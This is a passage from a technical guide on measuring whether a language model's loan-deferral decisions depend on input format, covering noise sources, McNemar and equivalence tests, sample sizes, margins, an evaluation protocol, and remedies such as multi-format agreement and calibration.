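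They then calculated the share of explained variation that came from the four irrelevant components rather than the persona. For example, if those components explain 30% of the variation and the persona explains 20%, this artifact share is 30/50 = 60%. Even in the largest models, the share exceeded 50% for some items. However, staying below 50% is a demanding standard because the combined effect of four components is compared with the effect of one. If all five mattered equally, the share would be 80%, so it can exceed 50% even when the persona matters more than any other component.

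The shares also depend on the choice of personas. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their persona descriptions may contain too little about personality to affect the answers much. A loan test would have the same weakness if all its applicants had similar finances, because even a small format effect would then look large relative to the differences between them. The evaluator should therefore use a realistic mix of applications and compare variation between formats with variation between applications.

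A small effect also does not prove that a model is robust. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to changes in some parts of the prompt, and the researchers concluded that it was failing to process those parts. A loan model that refers every application would also show no format effect.

### Whether human tests should be used on AI

Some researchers doubt that questionnaires like these measure anything in a language model. Sühr and colleagues object mainly that human tests are calibrated on people, but they also point out that a model can easily get a human-like score. On one personality test scored from 1 to 5, average human scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that ignored the questions and always chose 4 would score 3, within that range, on a scale with half its items reversed, because each 4 on a reversed item counts as 2.

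This objection applies to the personality test, not to the statistical methods. A loan application isn't a personality item, and a format test doesn't assume that a model's tendency to defer resembles a person's caution. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, the textbook that contains the chapter on validity, argues for borrowing the methods because average accuracy is little help in explaining why a model succeeds or fails. Invariance tests are also one of the main ways to detect the misuse that Sühr and colleagues criticize, and they recommend such tests. If the model of personality behind a test fits human answers but not a language model's, comparing their scores is unjustified.

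But a test can pass such checks and still fail to predict behaviour, so *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. Sühr and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such tests do not transfer to language models.

Replacing human concepts with AI-specific ones may not solve the problem either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about behaviours such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five consistent scales, but the correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings of their actual replies averaged 0.09. For guardedness, the scale nearest to deferral, it was −0.14, with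 a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.16. Llama 4 Maverick's answers rated it slightly less guarded than average, while people rated its replies as much more guarded than average.

Model scores also depended on the form of the questions. Contreras asked about the same behaviours through direct statements and through short scenarios with four options, and the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.07. A bank that wants to know how often a model will refer applications should therefore give it applications to decide, in the format the bank uses, rather than ask it how cautious it is.

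Sühr and colleagues also doubt that a test measures the same thing in every language model. They note that MMLU, which Global MMLU is based on, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so training a model on law could raise its score without making it more capable in general. A format test that pools 150 models has a similar problem, since some models may refer applications mainly because of missing values and others because of close decisions. Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem, but the results then apply only to the models tested. A bank that adopts a new model would have to run the test again.

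## Telling a format effect from noise, and showing that there is none

Some deferrals change even when the format has no effect, and the re-send rate does not capture every source of this noise. To show that the format does not matter, a bank also needs enough records to rule out a difference large enough to cause trouble.

### Noise from the model and the server

Random sampling is the most obvious source of noise. An evaluator can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time, but some answers still change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B twice at temperature zero on 25,282 test items, using the same command. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Running the model on an older type of graphics processor changed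 2.7%. These changes come from rounding, because with 16-bit numbers (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) can give slightly different results, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether refusals change when a server processes requests together in a batch. In the first of four studies, which used three small models, an automatic scorer's labels changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. The other 46 (73%) were errors by the scorer, which sometimes mislabeled a refusal when its wording changed. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. Only one person did this review, and it covered only apparent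 changes, so it could not find real changes that the scorer had missed.

When Kadadekar resent 55 of the suspect prompts, the label changed on 22 with the standard serving software and on none with a setting that makes results independent of the batch. Noise from batching doesn't always cancel out. Across 15 models, batching turned compliance into refusal 159 times and refusal into compliance 81 times, according to automatic scoring. Long HTML requests may be batched with different requests than short CSV requests are, so batching could produce a small overall shift that looks like a format effect.

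A provider can also change the model during the test. If a bank sends its JSON requests on Monday and its requests written as sentences on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like an effect of format. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a service can keep the same version name while its configuration drifts. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), outsiders rarely monitor services for such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4.

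Sending the versions of each record close together, in random order, largely prevents this. The bank can also send a fixed set of control requests throughout the test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of such requests that change outcome type, for example from answering to escalating, between versions of a system. This measure misses a switch from "approve" to "decline", because both are answers, so the bank should compare the decisions too. If the service returns token probabilities, they are more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* used them to detect changes as small as one step of further training.

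### Invalid replies and missed deferrals

An evaluator's software has to classify every reply as a decision, a deferral or invalid, and how it counts the invalid replies can reverse a result. Suppose a model defers on 300 of 1,000 applications when they are written in JSON, with no invalid replies, and on 280 when they are written in sentences, with 40 invalid replies. The deferral rate falls from 30% to 28% if invalid replies count as decisions, and to 29.2% if the evaluator leaves them out. It rises to 32% if they count as deferrals.

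The worst way to handle an unreadable reply is to replace it with a default decision and not record the replacement, as the software may have done in some of Khatchadourian's older records. If the default were "refer", a format that produced more unreadable replies would make the model seem more cautious.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer, reports a check of the parser used to sort the models' replies. The parser looks only at the final answer, so doubts in the model's reasoning do not count as abstention. It recognized every abstention worded "I don't know", 98.4% of those worded "Cannot be determined" and 96.5% of those worded "IDK". If a model abstained on 30% of records in both formats, but wrote "I don't know" for JSON and "IDK" for sentences, this parser would report rates of 30% and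 29%.

Some replies contradict themselves, for example by both abstaining and giving a substantive answer. Huang and colleagues found 53 contradictory or malformed replies among 3,220. Depending on the rule for handling them, the share of questions counted as answered ranged from 90.1% to 91.0%. These effects are small, but their trained model used one standard phrase for 97% of its abstentions, which makes them easy to parse.

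Simpler parsers can do much worse. Moon compared two automatic graders with hand-checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, while a fixed rule, which looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and otherwise matched the answer against a list, agreed with only 83.8%. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracted answers from the same replies, and a model's measured accuracy on mathematics problems moved from 23.2% to 56.6%. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of replies from each format by hand, without knowing which format each reply came from.

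### Comparing each record with itself

Once the replies are sorted, the evaluator can apply the McNemar test to the records whose deferral changed. If the model defers *b* records only in JSON and *c* records only in sentences, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the format has no overall effect, a changed record is equally likely to fall in either group, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With few changed records, it is safer to use an exact calculation that treats each one as a fair coin toss. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they are only testing whether a model has become worse. A format test needs to be two-sided because a format could make a model too cautious or not cautious enough.

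The evaluator has to store results so that each record's replies can be matched across formats. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work to tools, kept the outcomes of 5,000 problems in each condition but did not link them across conditions. Its equivalence test therefore had to use the averages of three runs.

Many records can change even when the net change is small, as happened with classifications. Kübler and colleagues found the following for Llama-3.1 8B.

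| Change to the model or hardware | Items whose score flipped | Change in accuracy | One-sided p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Older graphics processor | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and working memory | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The two 8-bit variants flipped almost the same share of items, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a test should focus on the direction of the flips, because some flips always occur and there is no natural rate to test against. That is reasonable for accuracy, but for deferral the number of flips also matters, because each one sends a person's application to a different place. The re-send rate provides the missing baseline. Singh recommends publishing both the net change and the share of changed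 items. Of the 1,707 published comparisons Singh collected between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed identical accuracy, but individual items had changed in 128 of those.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

A McNemar test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the sample is too small. In about 71% of the comparisons in Singh's collection, the sample was too small to show either a significant difference or equivalence within two percentage points. Kadadekar found no overall effect from mixing different kinds of requests in a batch, but reported that the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 points, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed.

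An equivalence test takes a meaningful difference as the null hypothesis, so the evaluator needs evidence to conclude that any difference is small. The evaluator first fixes a margin *m*, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true change is *m* or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −*m* or less. If the evaluator can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and *m*.

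Suppose a bank tests 1,000 applications with a margin of five percentage points. Compared with JSON, sentences change 80 applications from deferred to decided and 60 from decided to deferred. The deferral rate falls by (80 − 60)/1,000, or 2 points. Its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(140 − 0.4) / 1,000 ≈ 1.18 points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The second column shows a test with a tenth of the records and the same proportions.

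| | 1,000 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred in JSON only | 80 | 8 |
| Deferred in sentences only | 60 | 6 |
| Fall in deferral rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| McNemar statistic | 2.86 | 0.29 |
| p-value | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 90% interval for the fall | 0.1 to 3.9 points | −4.1 to 8.1 points |
| Equivalent within 5 points | yes | not shown |

Neither McNemar test is significant at the 5% level, but the two samples support different conclusions. With 1,000 records, the bank can say that the deferral rates are equivalent within its margin. With 100 records, using sentences could plausibly lower the rate by as much as 8 points or raise it by as much as 4, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

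The result for 1,000 records depends on pairing. Suppose the deferral rates were 30% in JSON and 28% in sentences. If the bank treated them as coming from two separate sets of applications, the interval for the difference would run from −1.3 to 5.3 points and the equivalence test would fail.

Although the deferral rates are equivalent, the model treated 140 applications, or 14%, differently when the format changed. If 3% change when the bank re-sends the same request, the format adds about 11 points. The 90% interval for that excess runs, at its widest, from 8.9 to 13.1 points. It excludes zero, so noise is not a plausible explanation. The format therefore barely affects the average deferral rate but does affect which applications the model defers.

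A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which uses a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the languages for four models. Each difference was at most 4.8 points, and all four models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of five, a difference of 4.8 points would almost certainly have failed, because its confidence interval would have extended past five.

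### How many records a test needs

If the true change is zero, the number of records needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × √*p* / *m*)²

Here *p* is the share of records whose deferral changes, in either direction.

| Share of records that change | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 476 | 1,071 |
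| 14% | 480 | 1,333 | 2,998 |

Singh publishes similar calculations but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. When the true change is zero, the estimate can miss the margin on either side, but 0.842 accounts for only one, so Singh's sample sizes give about a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%. If the true change is not zero, the test needs more records. For example, it needs about 960 with a true change of 2 points, a margin of 5 points and 14% of records changing.

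Repeated calls cannot replace additional records. Suppose the bank with 100 applications sends each one ten times in each format, and the repeats within a format always give the same result. It then has 80 changes in one direction and 60 in the other, as in the larger test. If it treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, the interval shrinks to 0.1 to 3.9 points and the bank wrongly declares equivalence, though it has learned nothing about other applications. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), which tested models on editing compiled programs, acknowledges this problem in its own McNemar test, where each task contributed five pairs. It therefore also reports how many tasks improved or got worse.

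Resampling by record avoids the mistake. A program draws at random 100 times from the 100 records, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each record together. It calculates the change in deferral and repeats the process about 2,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. Moon used the same draws for every model and condition, which preserves the pairing. If several applications come from one household, the program should draw households instead of records.

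Collecting several replies per record is still useful, because a single reply can't show how much replies vary. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) ran an equivalence test on one reply per case at temperature zero, and warns that its intervals don't include variation between runs.

### Testing many formats

Seven formats make 21 pairs. If no pair truly differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 66%. The evaluator can first use Cochran's Q, which extends the McNemar test to several conditions, to test whether any of the seven formats differs. To find out which pairs differ, the evaluator can then apply Holm's correction, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next smallest with 0.05/20 and so on, and stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

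To claim that all seven formats are equivalent, the bank needs all 21 pairs to pass the equivalence test, so it does not need to correct for multiple comparisons. If it instead claims equivalence only for whichever pairs pass, it has 21 chances to make a mistake and should correct for them. A bank that already uses JSON can compare only the other six formats with JSON, which reduces the number of comparisons from 21 to six.

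### Choosing a margin

Researchers often base the margin on the scale of their measurements. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48. Both also reported results for other margins, so readers can apply their own. For deferral, Moon decided before grading that a rise in abstention would count as clearly negligible only if the upper limit of its interval was below 3 points.

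A bank can derive its margin from costs instead. Suppose a review costs one unit and an error costs four. Referring an application on which the model has a 5% chance of error costs one unit and prevents an expected loss of 0.2, so it wastes 0.8. Letting the model decide an application with a 45% chance of error costs 1.8 units on average, which is also 0.8 more than the better choice. If the bank will accept a loss of 400 units per 10,000 applications, it can tolerate 500 wrong choices of either kind, so its margin is 5 percentage points in each direction.

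If an error costs ten units, the margin is no longer symmetrical. A needless referral now costs 0.5 units and a missed one 3.5. The same budget allows 800 needless referrals or 114 missed ones, so the deferral rate may rise by 8 points but fall by only about 1.1. In the test of 1,000 applications, where the rate fell by 0.1 to 3.9 points, the bank could no longer claim equivalence.

A margin for the net change does not limit the total damage. In that test, the format changed deferral decisions on about 11% of applications beyond the re-send rate, or 1,100 per 10,000. If each change were a mistake that wasted 0.8 units, the loss would be 880 units, more than twice the budget. Some of the changes will be improvements, but the bank can't assume so without knowing how the loans turned out. It therefore also needs a margin for how far the rate of changed decisions exceeds the re-send rate, and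 the example would fail if that margin were 5 points.

The bank has to fix both margins before it sees the results. Singh audited 16 claims about compressed models and found none with a margin stated in advance. Singh first used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, then withdrew the analysis because those differences were measured results, not standards anyone had set.

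### The protocol

1. Write down the margins and the planned tests, then choose the records. Include many near the deferral threshold, because Zhang and colleagues found that low-confidence decisions change most often. Kübler and colleagues found likely flips by running a model ten times with some randomness and discarding the items whose score never changed. This nearly halved one test set and kept 86% and 89% of the flips in two later comparisons. Don't reuse the replies that guided the selection. If the evaluator selects records because the model deferred them in JSON, those same replies can only change toward a decision.

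2. Weight the results to match the bank's real applications. Suppose 10% of them lie near the threshold, and a new format changes the treatment of 40% of those and 2% of the rest. In a sample drawn half from each group, 21% will change, but the figure for the bank is 5.8%.

3. Check that all versions of a record have the same content, using a round-trip check on the text that reaches the model.

4. Fix the instruction, the permitted answers, the response format, the model version and the settings.

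5. Send every version at least twice, in random order and within a short period, along with the control requests. Calculate a re-send rate for each format, because some formats produce noisier replies than others.

6. Count decisions, deferrals and invalid outputs separately for each format. Check a sample by hand, and publish the result for every record so that others can repeat the tests.

7. Test the overall shift in deferral. Give the net change with its 90% interval, the two counts *b* and *c*, and the excess of changed deferrals over the re-send rate.

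8. Look for effects on single records. This takes more calls than it might seem. With 1,000 records and Holm's correction, eight calls per format are too few to confirm an effect even if the model defers every time in JSON and never in sentences. It is cheaper to take the 140 records that changed and send only those again. Eight fresh calls per format are then enough to confirm a complete switch. DIF models can help to find out whether the affected records have something in common, such as a missing value.

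9. Compare calibration. Ask for the model's best guess and confidence on every record in a separate request without the option to defer. If the evaluator used only the decided records, each format would have its own selection of cases, and accuracy could differ for that reason alone. Resample by record to get intervals for the differences in accuracy, in mean confidence minus accuracy, and in AUROC. A sensible margin for confidence is the largest shift that would move an acceptable number of records across the deferral threshold.

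10. Compare the rankings of models last, because they depend on small differences. In Singh's experiment, two methods of compressing the same model swapped places in five of eight comparisons when only the random sample of text used for the compression changed. The evaluator should report a reversal between formats only if one model is clearly more cautious in JSON and clearly less cautious in sentences.

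## What to do when results depend on the format

Suppose a bank's model fails the format test. It approves some applications when they are formatted as JSON but declines the same applications when they are written in sentences, and this happens too often for random variation to explain. The bank could treat the difference as measurement error and try to remove it, or it could conclude that the model is unsure about these applicants and send their files to loan officers, which would raise the deferral rate.

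### Measurement error or a sign of doubt

The case for measurement error is strongest when a trivial change in format has a large effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. The separator doesn't affect how hard a question is, so a changed answer need not mean that the question was borderline for the model. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), Brucks and Toubia argue more generally that no prompt is neutral, and they recommend combining the responses to several prompts to offset the bias of each.

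The case for doubt rests on the margin account, in which a new format mostly flips decisions that were already close. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier research that found that a model's confidence in its output correlates with the output's stability across prompts. If changing the punctuation turns an approval into a refusal, the model probably favored approval only slightly, whatever confidence it stated.

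Acting on every sign of doubt creates much more work for human reviewers. In the table of ten invented applications near the start, the model referred three in each format. If the bank also referred every application that the model treated differently in the two formats, its loan officers would receive six.

The bank can use past cases to choose between the two readings. Suppose it has 1,000 old applications for which it knows the right decision, and it makes the model either approve or decline each one in both formats. The decisions differ on 100 applications, and on each of these exactly one format is right. If JSON is right on 52 and sentences on 48, neither format is reliable on these cases and a loan officer should review them. If JSON is right on 90, the sentence format is probably causing the errors. The bank can keep the JSON decisions, since 90% accuracy on such cases is well above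 a 75% threshold.

The bank can also check whether disagreement between formats helps predict errors beyond what the model's confidence already predicts. Among applications with the same confidence in JSON, the bank can compare the accuracy of the JSON decisions that stay the same in the second format with the accuracy of those that change. If both groups are equally accurate, the second format provides no extra warning.

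### Agreement between formats as confidence

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Lukas Voss uses disagreement between formats as a warning. Voss first asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from the WikiTableQuestions dataset and had them state their confidence. Average confidence ranged from 88.9% to 99.5%, but accuracy was only 65.5% to 76.2%.

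Voss's alternative, Multi-Format Agreement, ignores the stated confidence. It sends each question with the table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, at temperature zero, and keeps the most common answer. The confidence is

*c* = (number of formats that give the most common answer) / *K*

where *K* is the number of formats, here four. If a loan model approves an application in three formats and declines it in the fourth, its confidence in approval is 0.75.

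| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, format agreement | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.522 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.292 | 0.124 | 0.543 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.300 | 0.165 | 0.664 | 0.735 |

Format agreement lowered the ECE by 44% to 63%, although the GPT-4o figure comes from only 500 questions. It also separated right answers from wrong ones much better for every model except Gemini, whose stated confidence was already informative. When all four formats agreed, more than 85% of answers were right, compared with less than 40% when fewer than three agreed.

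Voss suggests that a model that gives the same answer in every format has understood the table instead of reacting to surface patterns, but also notes that the formats tend to agree on easier questions. A bank deciding which files to refer can treat disagreement between formats as a warning without knowing which explanation is right, but it can't use the agreement score as a probability without correction. For Llama-3.3-70B, format agreement averaged 87% while accuracy was 70%.

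An obvious alternative to comparing answers across formats is to ask the same question repeatedly in one format. Voss drew five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and measured how often they agreed. For Llama-3.3-70B on WikiTableQuestions, this agreement had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.737 for agreement across formats. Voss calls the two methods statistically equivalent, but set no equivalence margin, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.042 in favour of repeated sampling to 0.019 in favour of formats. Repeated sampling also produced more correct answers (80.4% compared with 69.6%). Part of that gap may come from the prompt, because only the format version asked the model to state its confidence.

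On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, format agreement again roughly halved the ECE of stated confidence. But repeated sampling did better for all three models that Voss tested with both methods.

| Model | AUROC, four formats | AUROC, five samples | ECE, four formats | ECE, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.776 | 0.854 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.132 | 0.105 |
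| GPT-4o-mini | 0.776 | 0.828 | 0.371 | 0.323 |

The main advantage of format agreement is therefore that it needs four requests instead of five. The two methods may also detect different problems. On a held-out half of WikiTableQuestions, Llama's AUROC was 0.728 with format agreement, 0.742 with repeated samples and 0.807 with a weighted combination of the two. But the combination takes nine requests per question, so a fair test would compare it with nine repeated samples.

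Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, made such a comparison between equal numbers of answers, but with paraphrased questions instead of table formats. They put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 and measured uncertainty by how much its answers varied in meaning. Six answers to one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, and twelve gave 0.835, while one answer to each of six wordings gave 0.849. On a second set of questions, switching from one wording to six raised the AUROC less, from 0.668 to 0.696.

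The benefit also depended on the model. With twelve requests on the trivia questions, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for Llama 2's chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base model, which had not been trained for conversation. These results are indirect evidence about formats, but they suggest that a bank could vary the table format and use random sampling at the same time. This experiment combined each new wording with random sampling, whereas Voss turned sampling off when changing the format.

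Cox and colleagues also split the variation in a model's answers into variation between wordings and variation within each wording. With six answers to each of two wordings, they expect about 17% of the variation to be between wordings if wording has no effect. For the chat model, the share was 38%. The same calculation for formats would separate the effect of format from sampling noise, but it wouldn't show whether that effect is an error or a sign of uncertainty.

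### Asking again about the least confident rows

Sending every application in several formats multiplies the cost, so a bank might do this only for doubtful ones. Zhang, Ye and Zha tested this idea on row classification. They took each model's least confident decisions on the original arrays and asked the model again with the row in each of four other formats: a list, sentences, JSON and a Markdown table. They combined the five answers by averaging the probabilities for the typed decision models and taking a majority vote for the ordinary language models.

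Asking again about every row raised Macro-F1 by 2.0 to 6.4 points for six of the seven models, but required four extra requests per row. Asking again about only the least confident 25% of rows required an average of one extra request per row and recovered 79% to 89% of the gain for the decision models and 64% to 86% for the language models. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen rows recovered 23% to 44%. These figures exclude Kev-27B, which lost 0.7 points when the researchers combined its answers for every row.

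Most of the gain came from no longer using the array format, which was the weakest for all six models that improved. The best single format came within 0.2 points of the combination or beat it. A bank that stopped using arrays could therefore improve nearly as much with one request per row. This part of the format effect behaves like measurement error that a better format removes.

### Errors that every format shares

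The same study also supports the other reading. Its results let us compare how accurate decisions were when they stayed the same under all six rewrites of the row (four formats and two column orders) and when they changed under at least one. The percentages below come from rounded figures, and accuracy refers to the decision on the original array.

| Model | Right, stable decisions | Right, changed decisions | Stable errors, share of all rows | Stable errors, share of all errors |
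|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 66% | 47% | 23% | 56% |
| Clef | 76% | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Kev-27B | 72% | 42% | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 82% | 53% | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 53% | 9% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75% | 47% | 17% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 47% | 20% | 51% |

Decisions that changed with the format were right only about half the time, so a bank with a 75% threshold should refer such cases, or at least ask the model again in a better format. But for Jev, Kev-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, even the decisions that stayed the same were right less than 75% of the time. A bank that referred every changed decision and acted on the rest would still miss between a third and a half of the errors with most models, and more than half with Jev.

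Stable errors were rarer when the models checked claims about tables, at 3% to 8% of claims, and made up 5% to 19% of the anomaly-detection samples. Measuring confidence by agreement between formats assigns 100% to each of these errors. The decision models' own probabilities are also of limited help in detecting errors. On row classification, low confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, but errors with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.74. Since these probabilities already identify most of the decisions that would flip, a second format may add little for a decision model. It is likely to add more for a model like GPT-4o, which stated nearly 100% confidence in everything.

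The bank needs information from outside the model to find stable errors. It could send a random sample of unanimous decisions to loan officers. If they overturn 20 of 100, the bank knows that unanimous decisions are right about 80% of the time, give or take 8 points, and can use that figure instead of 100%.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the deployment format | results that don't apply to the bank's own system | a new test whenever the software changes the format |
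| Report a range over formats | false precision in a published figure | a full test in each format |
| Set a threshold or recalibrate for each format | a shift in the level of confidence | cases with known answers in each format |
| Combine answers from several formats | many flips on borderline records | several requests per record |
| Train on varied formats | part of the model's sensitivity | training data, computing time and access to the model |

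A bank that knows which format it will use can estimate how its system will behave by testing in that format alone. If it can still choose the format, it should compare several first, because a better one improves later decisions at no extra cost per request. An evaluator who publishes results for users whose formats are unknown should report a range, such as "refers 22% to 31% of applications across seven formats". The range tends to widen as the evaluator tests more formats, and some of it is noise, so the evaluator should also list the formats and report how much results vary when identical requests are re-sent.

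For each format, the bank should find the confidence at which 75% of decisions are right and set the threshold there. It should not set thresholds just to make the referral rates equal, because a model that makes more errors in one format should refer more cases in that format.

Batch calibration is a correction that takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. From each permitted answer's log probability, it subtracts that answer's average log probability over a batch of cases. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared it with other remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. The formats differed in punctuation, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. Batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap between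 the best and worst format for six.

Batch calibration works badly when one answer is usually right, as it may be in lending. Suppose the average log probabilities in a batch correspond to 0.85 for "approve" and 0.15 for "decline". For an applicant with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the method in effect compares 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 with 0.30/0.15 = 2, and selects "decline". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class 90% of the examples, its performance fell more than that of any other method they tested.

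Averaging probabilities over formats significantly narrowed the gap for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because a single poor format could distort the average. Majority voting is less sensitive to a poor format. On ten of the tasks, it reduced the average gap from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy.

Averaging and majority voting can lead to different decisions on the same application. Suppose the probability of "approve" is 0.95 in JSON, 0.93 in a list, 0.94 in Markdown and 0.10 in an array. The average is 0.73, so a bank with a 75% threshold refers the application, while a majority vote approves it. The vote is the better rule if the array is a faulty format, but if the array has proved as reliable as the others, its low probability is a reason to refer.

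A bank can also reduce format effects by reading the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of having the model write its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy across formats from about 16 points to 1.5. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since a written answer counted only if it matched the expected text.

Training on varied formats has a mixed record. In the same comparison, light training on reformatted examples raised accuracy considerably but significantly narrowed the gap between formats for only one model. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on many wordings and layouts of 48 datasets and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score on the worst prompt rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between the best and worst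 prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance across the reported results. Two complex methods, which push the model toward similar outputs or similar internal representations for equivalent prompts, mostly did no better than simply training on one template at a time.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, varied the response format instead. They trained models on each question written as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. The share of questions that GLM4-9B answered correctly in all four formats rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rewriting about 30% of the training questions often produced most of the gain, while extra multiple-choice training helped little.

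None of this is direct evidence about table formats, and Zhang, Ye and Zha only propose training decision models on rewritten tables. Such training could make disagreement between formats a less useful warning of errors. If a model learns to give the same answer in every format without becoming more accurate, errors that used to vary with the format will be the same in all of them, and comparing formats will no longer reveal them. After such training, the bank would have to measure again how often decisions are right when all formats agree.
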